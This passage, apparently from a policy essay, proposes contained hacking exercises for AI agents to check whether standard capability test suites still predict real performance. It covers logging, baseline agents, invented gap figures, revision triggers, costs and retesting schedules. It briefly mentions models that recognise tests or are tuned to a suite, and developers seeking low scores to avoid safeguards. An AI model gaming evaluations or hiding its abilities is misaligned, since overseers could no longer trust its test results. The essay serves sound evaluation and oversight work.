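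The agents cannot reach the open internet. They attack only systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and a person can stop any run. The organisers release the full logs after perhaps six months, once the owners have repaired any real weaknesses and the scenarios are no longer in use. Zhang and colleagues found the logs from DARPA's final too incomplete for them to explain most individual successes and failures. They recommend recording intermediate results, decisions and snapshots of the environment.

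They also suggest that organisers enter a simple system of their own. In an AI exercise, this could be a basic agent with a downloadable model, which the organisers keep unchanged for every event. It would give the exercises a common baseline, which DARPA's semifinal and final lacked.

### When should the suite change?

Organisers should use the first exercise only for monitoring, as the car regulators did, because nobody knows yet how large a gap to expect. Suppose it gives these invented results for four of the eight models:

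| Model | Standard suite | Exercise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| B | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| C | 74% | 52% | 22 points |
| D | 82% | 37% | 45 points |

A, B and C score about 22 points lower in the exercise than in the suite because the exercise scenarios are harder. This gap isn't a fault in the suite, which still ranks those three models in the right order. D leads the suite but comes last in the exercise, so its strong performance under test conditions doesn't carry over to realistic ones.

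Bad luck with the scenarios is an unlikely explanation for D's larger gap. If D's results relative to the other models typically vary by 30 points from one scenario to the next, twelve scenarios give a standard error of 30/√12, or about nine points. D's gap is 23 points larger than the others', which is more than two and a half standard errors. The organisers should check the logs for other explanations. D may have trained on tasks much like those in the suite, or it may perform poorly against defenders.

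Three kinds of result should trigger a revision of the suite:

1. A model's gap differs from the other models' by more than a tolerance that the organisers published beforehand, and the difference reappears on a few reserve scenarios.
2. The average gap grows from one exercise to the next, but the unchanged baseline agent's gap doesn't. If the baseline's gap had grown by the same amount, the new scenarios would simply be harder. If it hasn't, the newer models' suite scores have probably become inflated.
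3. A model genuinely succeeds at something dangerous that its suite score had suggested was out of reach. One success is enough here, and regulators should act on it without waiting for a new suite.

The revision should address the cause of D's failure. The suite needs tasks with defenders if D failed because it ignored them, and new tasks if D had memorised the suite's format.

The tolerance can start wide and shrink, as the margin for cars did, but organisers also have to decide who has the authority to set it. In 2018 an EU court annulled the car margins, ruling that the European Commission had exceeded its powers in adopting them.

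### Cost, preparation and danger

Testing eight models on twelve scenarios, five times each, would take 480 runs. These would cost about $81,000 at $168 per run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range, or $480,000 at $1,000 per run, the cost of CRUX's App Store run. Governments can afford either amount. For comparison, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the seven finalists' spending on computing and models at $359,000.

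Building the scenarios would take far more work. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so a similar team would need five years to build twelve networks of that size. The organisers could instead build three networks and make four versions of each, with different software, passwords and weak points. But a mistake in one network, such as the faulty router setting in Zero Energy, would affect all four versions. Twelve scenarios made this way would provide less information than twelve unrelated ones, so the standard error would be larger than nine points.

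An exercise this small can't distinguish two models that are five points apart, but it doesn't need to, because the standard test suite is used to rank close competitors.

Developers will know the date of a scheduled exercise and can prepare. General preparation does no harm if it makes the model better at unseen problems. The danger is that a developer will enter a special version that customers never get. Car regulators deal with this problem by testing cars already on the road. AI testers could buy ordinary access to a model some weeks after the exercise and repeat a few reserve scenarios on an unannounced day. This check would work less well for a hacking exercise, because the public version may refuse the task. Developers might also want a low score in such an exercise, since a high one could bring extra safeguards, and tests on the public version can't reveal an ability that the developer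 has blocked.

Containment protects outsiders but rules out some real attacks, such as tricking a stranger into running malicious code. The organisers should therefore publish the exercise's limits with its results.

### A new leader every seven weeks

The leading model changes too often for annual or quarterly exercises to test every leader. In a 2026 table from Epoch AI, models led the company's capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. If every lead lasted that long, there would be seven or eight leaders a year. An annual exercise would test only one of them, and a quarterly exercise would miss nearly half.

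This objection rules out using the exercise as an approval test for each new model, but it is much weaker against using the exercise to check the suite. If models from several developers show about the same gap in March, testers have some reason to expect a similar gap for a model released in May, and they can run the suite on that model the day it comes out. The exercise therefore needs to cover a good range of models, but not all of them.

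The inference fails if the May model differs from the March ones in a way that affects the gap. Its developer may have trained it heavily on tasks like the suite's, or it may be better at recognising tests. The organisers can't rule this out in advance, but they can decide which models need an extra exercise. FMA lists major changes and incidents as reasons for financial firms to retest before the next scheduled date, and AI testers could adopt a similar rule. If the March models scored between 60% and 82% on the suite and the May model scores 95%, the March exercise is weak evidence about the May model, and the organisers should run their reserve scenarios on it straight away.
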